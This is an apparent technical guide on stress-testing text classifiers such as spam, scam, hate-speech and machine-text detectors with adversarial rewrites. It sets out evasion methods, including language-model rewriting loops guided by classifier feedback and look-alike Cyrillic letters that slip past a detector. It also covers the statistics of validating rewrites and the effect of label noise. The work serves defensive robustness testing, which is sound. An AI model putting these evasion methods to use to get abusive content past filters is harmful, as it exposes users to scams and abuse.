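| Unaltered | 90.2% | – |
| LLM-Attack | 89.1% | 13.0% |
| TextFooler | 78.3% | 56.5% |
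| BAE | 77.2% | 39.1% |

Wang and colleagues do not say how many texts the evaluators read, but all seven percentages are consistent with 92 judgments per row, or two evaluators each reading 46 texts. If that is right, LLM-Attack's texts scored one judgment below the unaltered texts and ten above TextFooler's. The advantage over the older methods is plausible, but two people's ratings of a few dozen texts cannot establish that the model's synonyms are as safe as leaving the text unchanged. The ratings also cover only single-word swaps, which give a model few chances to add or omit anything.

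Human studies of freer rewrites by newer models are scarce. Pfründer and colleagues tested stories that Llama 3.3 and human volunteers had reworded to fool the researchers' classifier. Each of 349 people read ten short summaries, each paired with an original or reworded story, and rated from 1 to 5 how realistically the story followed from the summary. Llama's versions scored about as high as the originals. The volunteers' versions scored lower, so the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of the 293.

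This is good evidence that Llama preserved the gist. However, the summaries were only three sentences long, so raters could not notice changes to details the summaries left out. The comparison also covered Llama's rewrites only as a group, so some of them may be invalid even though all were kept.

A rewrite can be fluent and still change the meaning of the original. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), annotators scored reworded abstracts of academic papers from 0 to 2 on both preservation of meaning and naturalness. One method tested was PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising a text until another model gives the target response. PAIR's abstracts read fairly naturally but did not preserve the meaning.

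### How a language model changes what a text says

A bad swap by an older program usually stands out, like the "sappy motorbike" in TextFooler's film review. A language model's mistakes are harder to spot because the sentences around them read well.

Softening is the mistake that matters most for abuse filters. A model may rewrite "Pay by Friday or everyone sees the photos" as "Please arrange payment by Friday to avoid any unpleasantness", which keeps the demand and the deadline but removes almost all of the threat. Sultana and colleagues read their rewrites of hateful and toxic comments and found that many had become less aggressive, and that whether they were still offensive often depended on the context.

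They did not count these cases, but their other results suggest there may be many. The hateful texts that had fooled GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B also fooled an older hate-speech classifier every time. Sultana and colleagues present this as a sign of a strong attack. The same result would also be expected if many of the texts were no longer hateful, because any good classifier would then let them through. By comparison, BERT-Attack's film reviews fooled other models less than 20% of the time. When a rewrite fools every available classifier, a developer should read it before counting it as a successful attack.

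Models also tend to correct spelling and smooth out clumsy sentences unless the prompt forbids it. In Pfründer and colleagues' experiment, Llama's rewrites raised the stories' reading level by seven to nine school grades on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which is based on the length of words and sentences. The volunteers' rewrites raised it by two to four. A scam message is still a scam after its errors are corrected, so its label is still correct, although the classifier can no longer use the errors as a clue. But if the classifier is meant to recognise the writing of language learners or children, the errors are part of what defines the class, and correcting them can make the label wrong.

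Models also drop and add facts. When Llama rewrote one of the experiment's stories, about taking a niece out for breakfast, it left out the time of the pick-up and the decision to ignore their diets, and added that the day was perfect for creating "lasting memories". The prompt set a limit of 20 words' difference from the original's length, but 52 of Llama's 330 attempts (16%) included at least one rewrite that was too short. With another prompt that set the same limit without mentioning deception, 22 of 330 rewrites were too short.

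Whether a missing fact matters depends on the task. Sultana and colleagues found that rewritten spam often had placeholders instead of links, phone numbers and email addresses. A spammer could put the details back, so the attack is still realistic, but the text may no longer contain a harmful request. When rewriting fake news, the models sometimes made up new scenarios. The rewritten story may still be false, but the original fact-check no longer covers it because the claims have changed.

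### What automatic checks miss

People can't read every rewrite, so developers filter them with programs. Three kinds of check are common, and each misses different errors.

Embedding similarity is the easiest check to run, but it is weakest on sentiment. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so encoders that learn from context give them similar vectors. A rewrite that changes only one or two words also keeps all the others, and Chiang and Lee point out that most encoders never learned to tell apart sentences that share nearly all their words. When they replaced up to ten words in news items with random common words, the similarity usually stayed above 0.80. Many attacks accept anything above about 0.85.

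Raising the similarity threshold helps preserve meaning, but fewer attacks succeed. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's minimum sentence similarity to 0.98 and its minimum word similarity to 0.9, and added a grammar checker. On short film reviews, the average score for preserving meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18, but the attack success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Hauser and colleagues object that such thresholds also reject word swaps that people accept. A sentence threshold of 0.98 is probably far too strict for freer rewrites, since even PP3D's light paraphrases averaged 0.934, although that figure may come from a different encoder.

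Word vectors can do better than sentence vectors if developers adjust them to push opposites apart. Chiang and Lee tested how well one such set distinguished true synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The set scored 0.980 when the other words were opposites, but only 0.627 when they were synonyms for a different sense of the word. A word-level check therefore helps catch synonym replacements that reverse the meaning, but it can't compare sentences with different structures.

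Entailment models address meaning more directly. They estimate whether one text must be true if another is. Running the test in both directions shows what kind of change the rewrite made. Suppose the original is "Your computer has a virus":

| Rewrite | Does the original entail the rewrite? | Does the rewrite entail the original? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a virus on your computer. | Yes | Yes | None |
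| Your computer has a problem. | Yes | No | Detail lost |
| Your computer has a virus that copies passwords. | No | Yes | Claim added |
| Your computer has no viruses. | No | No | Meaning reversed |

The second and third rewrites would still suit a technical-support scam, so requiring entailment in both directions would discard some valid examples. The test also works poorly on text that makes no claims. "Call now" is neither true nor false, and a rewrite can remove most of an insult's force without changing any facts. Entailment models also make mistakes. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler changed the answers of BERT entailment models about 95% of the time. Many of those altered texts were probably invalid, but a checker this sensitive to odd synonyms should not be the final test of a synonym swap.

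Judge models are the most flexible option, since a prompt can describe any labelling rule. Their main fault is that they score rewrites too high. When Sultana and colleagues used Llama 3 70B as the judge, it gave high similarity scores to spam rewrites that were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them. It gave 1 or 2 to pairs it treated as different and 6 or more to the rest, so moving the threshold within that gap would not have changed which rewrites passed. Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as the judge instead.

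A lenient judge can also make the weaker attack look better. On text-message spam, the simpler of the two attacks beat the more elaborate one by 74.0% to 63.5% when Llama was used in every role, but lost by 25.3% to 51.5% when GPT-4o was. Switching models also changed the target classifier and the rewriting model, so the judge may not explain the whole reversal, but the fragments that Llama approved probably contributed.

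Vague rewrites cause a similar problem. *SPARTA* (2025) tests models that find objects in images from written descriptions. One paraphrase referred to a sauce so indirectly that it could have meant sauce, oil or dressing, but language models still rated such paraphrases as valid.

Judges also disagree with each other. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to check the same 250 paraphrases by Claude. GPT-4.1 found that six had lost the original meaning, and Gemini found 20, so they must have disagreed on at least 14 texts. The paper averages the two results to get a failure rate of 5.2%, but without human labels there is no way to tell which judge was more accurate.

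The wording of the question can reduce some of these errors. A request for a similarity score invites a generous guess, while a request for a list makes the judge look for particular changes. For example:

> List every claim, threat, insult, instruction and contact detail in text A that is missing, weaker or different in text B. Then list everything that text B adds. If there are no differences, return "none".

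A developer can also show the judge only the rewrite and ask for its class. This is closer to the definition of validity, but it makes the judge another classifier, which may also misclassify the rewrite. Judges mislabel some unaltered texts too. In *LBA*'s check, GPT-4o correctly labeled 91.5% of the original film reviews and 89.4% of the original news items, so about one text in ten would have failed before being altered. Using the same model to write and to judge adds another risk, because a model that softens a threat by mistake is unlikely to detect the error when judging the result.

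### Auditing a sample blind

Before using a set of rewrites, a developer should have people check a sample. The following procedure borrows from the better human studies.

1. Write down the labelling rule, including hard cases. For a toxicity filter, the rule should say whether a politely worded threat counts.
2. Pick rewrites at random from each class and each strength. For a stress test, pick a separate sample from the rewrites that fooled the classifier. This group probably has more invalid texts than the full set, because reversing the meaning is an easy way to change a classifier's answer.
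3. Mix in a similar number of unaltered texts, but do not include the original of any rewrite in the sample.
4. Hide the expected label, the classifier's answer and the source of each text.
5. Ask at least three people to label every text independently, and let them answer "cannot tell". A rewrite is valid if most of them give it the original label.
6. Afterwards, show each rewrite beside its original with the changes highlighted, and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. Record what went wrong, such as softening or a lost fact.

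The order in which annotators read the original and the rewrite matters, because those who read the original first know which label to expect and will tend to find it in the rewrite.

Suppose that the raters find 12 invalid rewrites in a sample of 200, or 6%. The rate in the full set could be higher or lower, because another sample would contain different texts. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a plausible range. If p is the rate in the sample and n is the number of texts, the limits are

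[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p at 0.06 and n at 200, the range is about 3.5% to 10.2%. A set of 10,000 rewrites would therefore contain somewhere between 350 and 1,020 invalid ones. Narrowing the range takes a lot more reading. With 48 invalid texts out of 800, the rate is the same and the interval is still 4.6% to 7.9%. Small samples can be falsely reassuring, since finding no invalid rewrites among 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

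The unaltered texts show how much of the 6% is due to the rewriting. If the raters also reject the original label for eight of 200 unaltered texts, or 4%, then much of the apparent problem comes from the data set's own labels or from an unclear rule. The developer should also split the result by class. The twelve invalid texts could be ten out of 100 toxic comments and two out of 100 harmless ones, a pattern that a model would produce if it softened insults.

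The developer can use the same sample to test a judge model. Suppose the judge rejects 15 of the 200 rewrites, including nine of the 12 invalid ones. Discarding those 15 would leave three invalid rewrites among 185, or 1.6%, but would also remove six valid ones. The estimate is rough because the sample has only 12 invalid rewrites, but the developer learns more from it than from the judge's verdicts on the other 9,800.

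## How is a classifier stress-tested with rewrites?

A stress test compares a finished classifier's errors on original texts with its errors on rewrites of those texts. In a fixed test, the tester prepares the rewrites in advance and can use them on any classifier. In an adaptive test, the rewriting model receives feedback on whether each attempt caused an error and can try again. Fixed tests take fewer resources and their results are easier to compare, but they usually find fewer errors.

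### Preparing the texts and the threshold

The classifier should never have trained on the originals, and every rewrite should stay in the same data split as its original. Suppose a developer makes five versions of each scam page, shuffles them and divides them into training and test data. Most of the test pages will have a near-copy in the training data, so the classifier may do well only because it has already seen almost the same text. To prevent this, the developer can give each original and its rewrites the same identifier and split the data by identifier. Pages from one scam campaign often share most of their wording, so they should share an identifier too.

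The tester then sets the threshold on unaltered texts, for instance so that the classifier flags 1% of the harmless ones, and keeps the same threshold for the rewrites. If rewriting raises the scores of harmless texts, users will get more false alarms. Resetting the threshold on the rewrites would hide this problem by bringing the false alarm rate back to 1%.

A badly chosen threshold can also make a classifier look robust. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a detector of machine-written text. At its default threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed these false alarms, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of machine-written texts. One attack succeeded 30% of the time at the default threshold and 97% of the time at the stricter one. The detector had resisted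 most attacks at the default threshold partly because it flagged so much text, including human writing.

A stress test needs rewrites of both harmful and harmless texts. Sultana and colleagues rewrote only harmful texts, which suits a study of attackers but cannot show whether a classifier wrongly flags harmless rewrites, such as emails that people asked a chatbot to tidy up.

### Adding a neutral rewrite

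A classifier may fail on adversarial rewrites simply because a language model's style is unfamiliar to it. To find out, the tester can add a control: an ordinary paraphrase by the same model, with no mention of a classifier and about the same amount of change. Here are some invented results for a filter tested on 500 scams and 500 harmless messages:

| Version | Scams missed | Harmless messages flagged |
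|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2% | 1% |
| Neutral rewrite | 5% | 4% |
| Adversarial, level 1 | 6% | 4% |
| Adversarial, level 2 | 9% | 4% |
| Adversarial, level 3 | 17% | 5% |
| Wrong on at least one adversarial level | 21% | 7% |

Rewriting itself causes most of the false alarms, since even a neutral paraphrase raises them from 1% to 4%. Missed scams, however, increase mostly at the strongest level of rewriting. Without the neutral paraphrase as a control, both increases would seem to come from the adversarial prompt.

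*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that receives an instruction and a list of possible answers with each text. The first control ran Jev eight times on each unchanged text, because its answers can vary, and the second used four neutral paraphrases of each text. Language models then checked whether the original labels still applied to the altered texts. The table gives the share of texts that Jev got wrong on at least one try.

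| Texts | Unchanged, eight runs | Four neutral paraphrases | All attacks | All attacks, after label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam data | 2.1% | 5.2% | 83.5% | 54.6% |
| Film reviews | 0.0% | 2.0% | 96.9% | 70.4% |
| Security incidents | 10.0% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 10.0% |

For the security incidents, attacks that passed the checks succeeded no more often than a control that asked the same question eight times. The test covered only 30 cases, but without the control, the 26.7% success rate might have seemed alarming.

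The comparison favours the attacks somewhat. Each paraphrase control had four tries, while the attacks on the spam messages and film reviews came from eight methods, some of which tested thousands of versions before choosing one. A fairer control would have the same number of tries as the attack.

### Scoring several rewrites of one original

Lan and colleagues report two success rates. The rate per rewrite is the share of rewrites that succeed, and the rate per original is the share of originals with at least one successful rewrite. Both rates cover only originals that the classifier labelled correctly.

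The rate per rewrite and the rate per original can differ widely. Suppose a tester rewrites 100 scam messages once at each of five levels, and ten rewrites at each level fool the filter. The rate per rewrite is 10%. If rewrites of the same ten messages succeed at every level, the rate per original is also 10%, but if different messages succeed each time, it is 50%. The first result suggests that the filter has learned a few kinds of scam badly, which more training examples might fix. In the second case, a spammer who sends all five versions of each message could get at least one version of half the messages through.

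A tester should report the error rate at each level of rewriting as well as the worst result for each original text, since the worst result alone doesn't show which changes caused the errors. The tester should also use the same number of rewrites for each original.

Five rewrites of one message may all fail together if the message is unusual, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester can draw a new sample of originals at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result from all of their rewrites. Doing this a thousand times gives a range of plausible values. Drawing individual rewrites instead would make the range too narrow.

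Reports should also give accuracy beside attack success rate, which can make a weak classifier look robust because it leaves out every text that the classifier already gets wrong. In a later part of their study, Lan and colleagues tested 30 models on 141 altered texts. A small model, GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M, had the lowest attack success rate, 11.4%, but it labelled only 49.6% of the originals and 46.8% of the altered texts correctly. The accuracy of a model from Perplexity fell much further, from 94.3% to 75.9%, but it was still far more accurate on the altered texts.

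### Correcting for rewrites that changed class

Suppose a tester has 1,000 texts that a two-class filter labelled correctly, and makes one rewrite of each. The filter's prediction changes for 300 of the rewrites, so the attack's apparent success rate is 30%. Careful readers then find that 120 of the 1,000 rewrites belong to the other class. The filter's prediction changed for 90 of those 120, so 90 of the 300 apparent errors were correct answers.

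| | Prediction changed | Prediction stayed the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class unchanged (valid) | 210 errors | 670 correct | 880 |
| Class changed (invalid) | 90 correct | 30 errors | 120 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Let N be the number of rewrites, F the number of changed predictions, D the number of rewrites that changed class, and G the number of those that the classifier followed. The valid success rate is

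(F − G) / (N − D) = (300 − 90) / (1,000 − 120) = 210/880 = 23.9%.

The test also missed 30 errors because it used the original labels. In those cases, the rewrite had changed class but the filter kept its old answer. For example, a scam might have become a harmless message that the filter still flagged. These errors count toward overall accuracy but not the attack success rate, because a successful attack must keep the original class. With corrected labels, the filter made 240 errors on the 1,000 rewrites, so its accuracy was 76%, rather than the 70% calculated from the original labels.

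Counting invalid rewrites penalizes good classifiers most. A perfect filter would have changed its label on all 120 rewrites whose class had changed, and the uncorrected test would have given it a 12% attack success rate even though it made no errors. If the filter had changed its label on only 36 of those 120, the same proportion as in the whole set, the success rate on valid rewrites would have been 264/880, or 30%, and the correction would have made no difference. The correction matters when invalid rewrites are more common among the apparent successes than in the whole set, as they probably are in most tests.

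The tester could have people read only a sample of the 1,000 rewrites, such as 100 of the 300 that changed the prediction and 100 of the other 700. If they find 30 invalid texts in the first sample and four in the second, the estimates for the full groups are 90 and 28. That leaves an estimated 882 valid rewrites, of which 210, or 23.8%, changed the prediction. With samples of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 21% and 26%.

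*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts only valid successes but divides by every text the classifier originally labelled correctly, which gives 210/1,000, or 21.0%, in the example. The 21.0% is the chance that an attempt by this rewriting model produces a text that is both valid and misclassified. The 23.9% is the chance that the classifier fails when given a valid rewrite, so it measures the classifier better. A report should state which denominator it uses.

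Checking whether rewrites are valid can greatly lower their measured success rate. Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B rewrite 400 false claims, then gave the rewrites to fact-checking classifiers together with evidence that refuted the originals. In one case, where the rewrites dropped or weakened details, the validity check reduced the success rate from 78.40% to 0.27%. These percentages match 294 successes and one valid success among the 375 claims that one classifier had labelled correctly. A claim that a film came out in 2010 is false if the film came out in 2007, but removing the year can leave a true statement, which the classifier is right not to reject.

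Their check breaks the original claim into small factual statements and tests whether the rewrite still implies each one. It allows additions, because a false claim is still in the text when the rewrite adds other facts around it. The check agreed with human annotators on 87.5% of 400 pairs. However, the annotators rejected about a fifth of the rewrites it accepted, so even a corrected success rate can be too high.

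Validity checks can also change which classifier looks best. Lan and colleagues altered texts to attack Jev, then tried them on five other models. Before the label checks, the attacks had the lowest success rate per original against Bosun, 38.9%, compared with 48.8% against AutoTrust. After the checks, Bosun had the highest rate of the five, 22.5%, and AutoTrust the lowest, 12.5%. The rate for Jev fell from 69.7% to 36.6%.

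The checked rates may be somewhat too low. The check discarded a text if either of two language models failed to recover its original label, and texts that are hard for Jev may also be hard for those models.

### Letting the rewriting model try again

A fixed set of test texts is useful for comparing versions of a classifier, but a developer who keeps adjusting the classifier after each run will gradually fit it to those texts. Comparing different classifiers on texts built by attacking one of them is also unfair. When Lan and colleagues used Charmer, a method that edits individual characters, against Jev, it succeeded on 93.1% of the label-checked texts. The same texts fooled the other five models only 12.9% to 28.2% of the time.

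In an adaptive test, the program starts a new search for every classifier and continues until it succeeds or runs out of tries. In Sultana and colleagues' tests, the rewriting model had up to eight rounds. After each round, it received feedback on whether its rewrite had fooled the classifier and whether a judge model had rated the text close enough to the original.

They tested two versions of this loop. The simpler one passed on only those two results, at a cost of $0.015 per input on GPT-4o. The other also had a language model analyse the classifier's decision and revise the instructions, which cost $0.070. For comparison, they ran PromptAttack, which gets no feedback. These are the success rates against GPT-4o:

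| Harmful texts | Unguided | Simple feedback | Feedback with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 1.0% | 25.3% | 51.5% |
| A second spam set | 0.0% | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 0.0% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 0.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Fake news | 1.2% | 63.1% | 65.5% |

Unguided rewrites fooled Llama 3 70B in 0% to 1.1% of cases, while the two feedback methods fooled it in 60% to 100%. A fixed test with the unguided rewrites would have made both models seem almost impossible to fool.

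The unguided attack ran without its quality filters, so its low rates are not due to filters rejecting rewrites that changed too much. The true rates for the feedback methods are probably lower than those in the table, because the judge accepted some invalid rewrites, but correcting for this probably would not close such a large gap.

Feedback explains only part of the gap. The guided methods also gave the rewriting model more freedom to restructure the text, and they often succeeded at the first attempt, before any feedback. Pfründer and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because the same model did all the rewriting. Its success rate on invented stories rose by 37 percentage points between the first attempt and the tenth, though some of that gain may come from having more attempts. A tester can measure the effect of feedback by also giving the model the same number of attempts without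 telling it the results.

People can also do the rewriting instead of a model. Pfründer and colleagues recruited 330 volunteers and asked them three questions to check that they understood the task, such as what the classifier's label and confidence score meant. They excluded the 37 who got two or more wrong. Without this check, a tester may mistake the volunteers' confusion for robustness in the classifier.

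At Sultana and colleagues' prices, an adaptive test of 1,000 texts would cost between $15 and $70, so cost is rarely a good reason to avoid one. Checking the results is the bigger expense. The search stops when the classifier is wrong and the judge approves the rewrite, so it tends to collect texts on which the judge is wrong too. People should therefore read a larger share of the successful rewrites from an adaptive test than from a fixed one.

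The tester also has to decide what feedback from the classifier the attack can use. Sultana and colleagues provided only the predicted label, which is roughly what a spammer learns when a message gets through or bounces. TREPAT, the attack by Przybyła and colleagues, uses the classifier's numerical score to guide its searches, though outsiders usually cannot see that score. For a developer, the score is worth using because it shows whether a failed attempt came close.

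### How many attempts are enough?

Przybyła and colleagues tested TREPAT on classifiers that detect four kinds of misinformation, with a limit of 50 queries per text. They compared the full version of TREPAT with BERT-Attack, which replaces one word at a time, and with a simpler version of TREPAT that uses the language model's rephrasings whole. The table gives the share of texts for which each attack changed a BERT classifier's prediction.

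| Task | Average length | BERT-Attack | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | TREPAT, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 34.6% | 56.3% | 38.7% |
| False claims, with evidence | 41 words | 30.9% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Rumours | 320 words | 5.3% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Highly partisan news | 709 words | 0.0% | 30.0% | 18.5% |

BERT-Attack uses one query per word to find the most important words, so on a 709-word article it reaches the query limit before changing anything. Its 0.0% success rate on news articles therefore doesn't show that the classifier can resist changed words. When Przybyła and colleagues had it choose words in random order instead, it succeeded on 11.0% of the articles.

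Whole rephrasings changed the most predictions, but they also differed more from the original. On propaganda, their meaning-similarity score averaged 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the small changes. The uncorrected rates therefore probably exaggerate the advantage of whole rephrasings. In a blind comparison, two linguists judged that TREPAT's texts preserved meaning better than those of the best competing attack in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. This comparison doesn't establish that all of TREPAT's texts were valid.

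The best attack also depended on the query limit. Both versions of TREPAT beat the older methods with 10 to 100 queries, but at 250 queries BeamAttack, a word-replacing method with a wider search, began to show an advantage. On other text classifiers, the attack in *LBA* also kept improving as its query limit grew, for both short film reviews and longer Yelp reviews.

A small budget of rewrite attempts makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of fooling classifier A and a 10% chance of fooling classifier B, independent of earlier attempts. If p is the chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which rises with k.

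| Attempts | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 8 | 15% | 57% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |
| 200 | 98% | Almost 100% |

After eight attempts, A seems safe from most attacks, but after 200 the two are almost equally vulnerable. A is still better, because an attacker needs about five times as many attempts on average to fool it. Real attempts are not independent, and some texts are much harder to attack than others, but the success rate can only rise as a given search continues.

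Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found this effect in search engines. They attacked retrievers, which rank passages by relevance to a query, by changing characters and words in irrelevant passages until one ranked first. One search kept eight versions at each step, tried eight variants of each, and ran for up to 128 steps. A larger one kept 16 versions, tried 16 variants of each, and ran for up to 512 steps, so it could test 16 times as many variants. A retriever trained to resist such edits seemed to have a much bigger advantage over an ordinary retriever in the smaller search than in the larger one.

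These attacks used typos and word edits against a retriever, so their exact budgets do not apply to rewording scams, but the reporting method does. Tamber and colleagues recorded how many edits each successful attack needed, which can still distinguish two models when nearly every attack succeeds. For a text filter, the tester can plot the success rate after one attempt, two attempts and so on. If the curve is still rising at the last attempt, the final rate applies only to that number of attempts.

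Larger searches also produce more invalid texts. One of Tamber and colleagues' successful attacks made 407 edits and turned the second half of a passage about trees into gibberish. That is still a valid attack on a search engine, because gibberish should never rank first. A scam message garbled like this would persuade nobody, so a larger search for attacks on a filter must check at every step that the text is still valid.

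### Is rewording the hardest test?

Some classifiers handle new wording but fail when a few characters change. Creanga and Dinu replaced Latin letters in machine-written texts with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а". The text looks almost the same to a reader, so the correct label stays the same. But the detector splits text into fragments, and a foreign letter inside a word turns a common fragment into a rare or unknown one.

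Replacing 20% of the characters let 41% of the texts evade the detector, and replacing 5%, or about 15 characters per text, let 13% evade it. Only 5% evaded it after three rounds of rewording by Mistral-7B, and 2% after translation through French and German and back into English. A search that tried word swaps on the detector found nothing worth changing in 49 of 50 texts.

NFKC normalisation, a standard clean-up that merges many variant forms of the same character, left the evasion rate at 41% because it treats Cyrillic and Latin letters as different characters. Creanga and Dinu then added a table that maps common look-alikes to Latin letters before the detector receives the text, and the rate fell to 2%. An attacker could still use characters missing from the table, so a tester should include some of those too.

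This experiment tested one detector, at a threshold that also flagged most formal human writing, and Mistral had no feedback from the detector while rewording, so the result does not prove that rewording is harmless. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) reports that, across eight detectors, paraphrases guided by a detector's score lowered detection at a 1% false positive rate more than plain paraphrases did.

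Lan and colleagues' results suggest that how much an attack searches can matter more than the kind of edit it makes. On the text-message spam data, Charmer, which edits characters, succeeded on 50.5% of texts after label checks, while PromptAttack's two sentence-level methods succeeded on 3.1% and 2.1%. Charmer averaged 5,756 queries per text across four data sets, including this one, while the PromptAttack methods averaged about 15. DeepWordBug also edits characters, but it averaged 115 queries and succeeded on only 3.1% of the spam texts.

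A stress test should therefore include character changes as a separate scale, with its own search budget. Which changes to test depends on how the classifier gets its text. Look-alike letters are a serious threat to an email filter that reads the characters directly. They should be much less of a threat to PP3D, because Tesseract reads the shapes on the screen, and a Cyrillic "а" has the same shape as a Latin one.

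## What do wrongly labelled rewrites do to a trained classifier?

A rewrite that changes the text's class but keeps the original's label adds label noise to the training data. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern the classifier can learn.

### How many labels are wrong?

Suppose a developer makes k rewrites of each of n correctly labelled originals, and a share d of the rewrites change class. The training set has n + kn texts, of which dkn have the wrong label, so

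noise rate = kd / (1 + k).

Suppose the originals are all labelled correctly and a fraction d of the rewrites are labelled wrongly. With one rewrite per original, the noise rate of the whole set is d/2. As the number of rewrites per original, k, grows, the originals make up less of the set and the noise rate approaches d.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 originals and one rewrite of each at five levels:

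| Texts | Number | Share that changed class | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Level 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Level 2 | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| Level 3 | 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| Level 4 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Level 5 | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Total | 6,000 | – | 1,590 |

The average d is 31.8%, so the noise rate is (5 × 0.318) / 6, or 26.5%. Keeping only the first three levels lowers the noise rate to 4.75%, or 190 wrong labels among 4,000 texts.

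Wrong labels may be more common in one class than the other, which the overall rate doesn't show. If the developer rewrites only scams, every error is a text that is no longer a scam but still has the scam label, and the classifier will tend to raise false alarms. Class weighting can magnify this effect. King and colleagues trained PP3D with a class-weighted loss, which makes each scam count for more because scams are the smaller class. If each scam counts five times as much as a harmless page, each wrongly labelled rewrite of a scam does too.

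### Random and systematic errors

Classifiers can tolerate many random labelling errors. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, trained BERT on news items about four topics after replacing some of the labels at random. With 70% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by only about 10%. The errors were spread evenly over the other three topics, so the right label was still the most common, appearing on 30% of a topic's items, compared with about 23% for each wrong label.

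Systematic errors did more harm. The labels for news in Hausa, a West African language, came from rules, such as labelling a text "Africa" if it named an African country or capital. About half of these labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with correct labels. The Hausa set was also smaller, with 2,045 training texts instead of 108,000, which may explain part of the difference.

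Zhu and colleagues also compared BERT's loss, a measure of its error on each example, for right and wrong labels. When the wrong labels were random, their losses were much higher, so they stood out. When the labels came from rules, the losses overlapped more, and BERT learned right and wrong labels at similar rates. This is probably because a rule makes the same mistake whenever certain words appear, so the classifier can learn the mistake as if it were a real pattern.

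Rewrites that change a text's class but keep its label also cause systematic labelling errors. Unlike random errors, these are tied to particular words. For example, a training set might contain "Your computer is infected" and the inverted version "Your computer is protected", both labelled as scams. Given thousands of such pairs, the classifier can fit the labels by ignoring the words that decide the class, "infected" and "protected", and relying on words that both versions share, such as "computer".

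The share of wrong labels among similar texts also matters more than the overall share. In the invented example, 26.5% of all labels are wrong, but 90% are wrong at level 5. The classifier cannot average out the errors at that level because most of the labels are wrong.

Even random errors are not always harmless. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports experiments on Yelp reviews with two classes, using deliberately corrupted data instead of rewrites or labels from a language model. The table gives the accuracy of three models:

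| Training data | GPT-2 | Qwen2 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% of labels flipped | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% of labels flipped | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% of labels flipped | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |
| Typos in 40% of reviews | 90.9% | 94.2% | 94.1% |

Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs. Even so, the typos did almost no damage, while flipping 40% of the labels hurt all three models. Misspelled rewrites are therefore probably safe to train on if their labels are still correct.

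### Excessive invariance

A classifier is excessively invariant if it gives the same answer after a small change to the text changes the correct label. In the earlier notation, f(x′) = f(x) although c(x′) ≠ c(x). Adversarial rewrites cause the opposite error. An excessively invariant scam filter might flag both "Your computer is infected, so call us" and "Your computer is not infected, so there is no need to call".

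Researchers first studied the problem in images. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that training classifiers to resist small changes made them more likely to miss changes that mattered. For *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits until people read them as different digits. With the largest changes they allowed, an ordinary classifier agreed with people on 51% of these images, while five classifiers designed to resist small changes agreed on 8% to 27%.

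Another classifier was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy under any change of that size. Its labels matched people's on only 12% of the 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that such small changes never turn one digit into another.

The same problem arises in text. A classifier trained to ignore every change up to the size of "perfect" to "spotless" would also have to ignore the change from "good" to "bad", which takes fewer character edits.

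Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested this trade-off on two tasks that compare sentences. One asks whether a statement follows from another, and the other asks whether two questions on the website Quora are duplicates. A synonym attack succeeds if replacing words with synonyms changes a correct answer. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite, and succeeds if the answer stays the same when it should probably have changed. These are the success rates against BERT:

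| Training method | Statements: synonym attack | Statements: antonym attack | Questions: synonym attack | Questions: antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER, which randomly replaces words with near neighbours throughout training, gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made antonym attacks more successful. Every method's accuracy on unaltered text stayed within one percentage point of the accuracy from ordinary training, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem.

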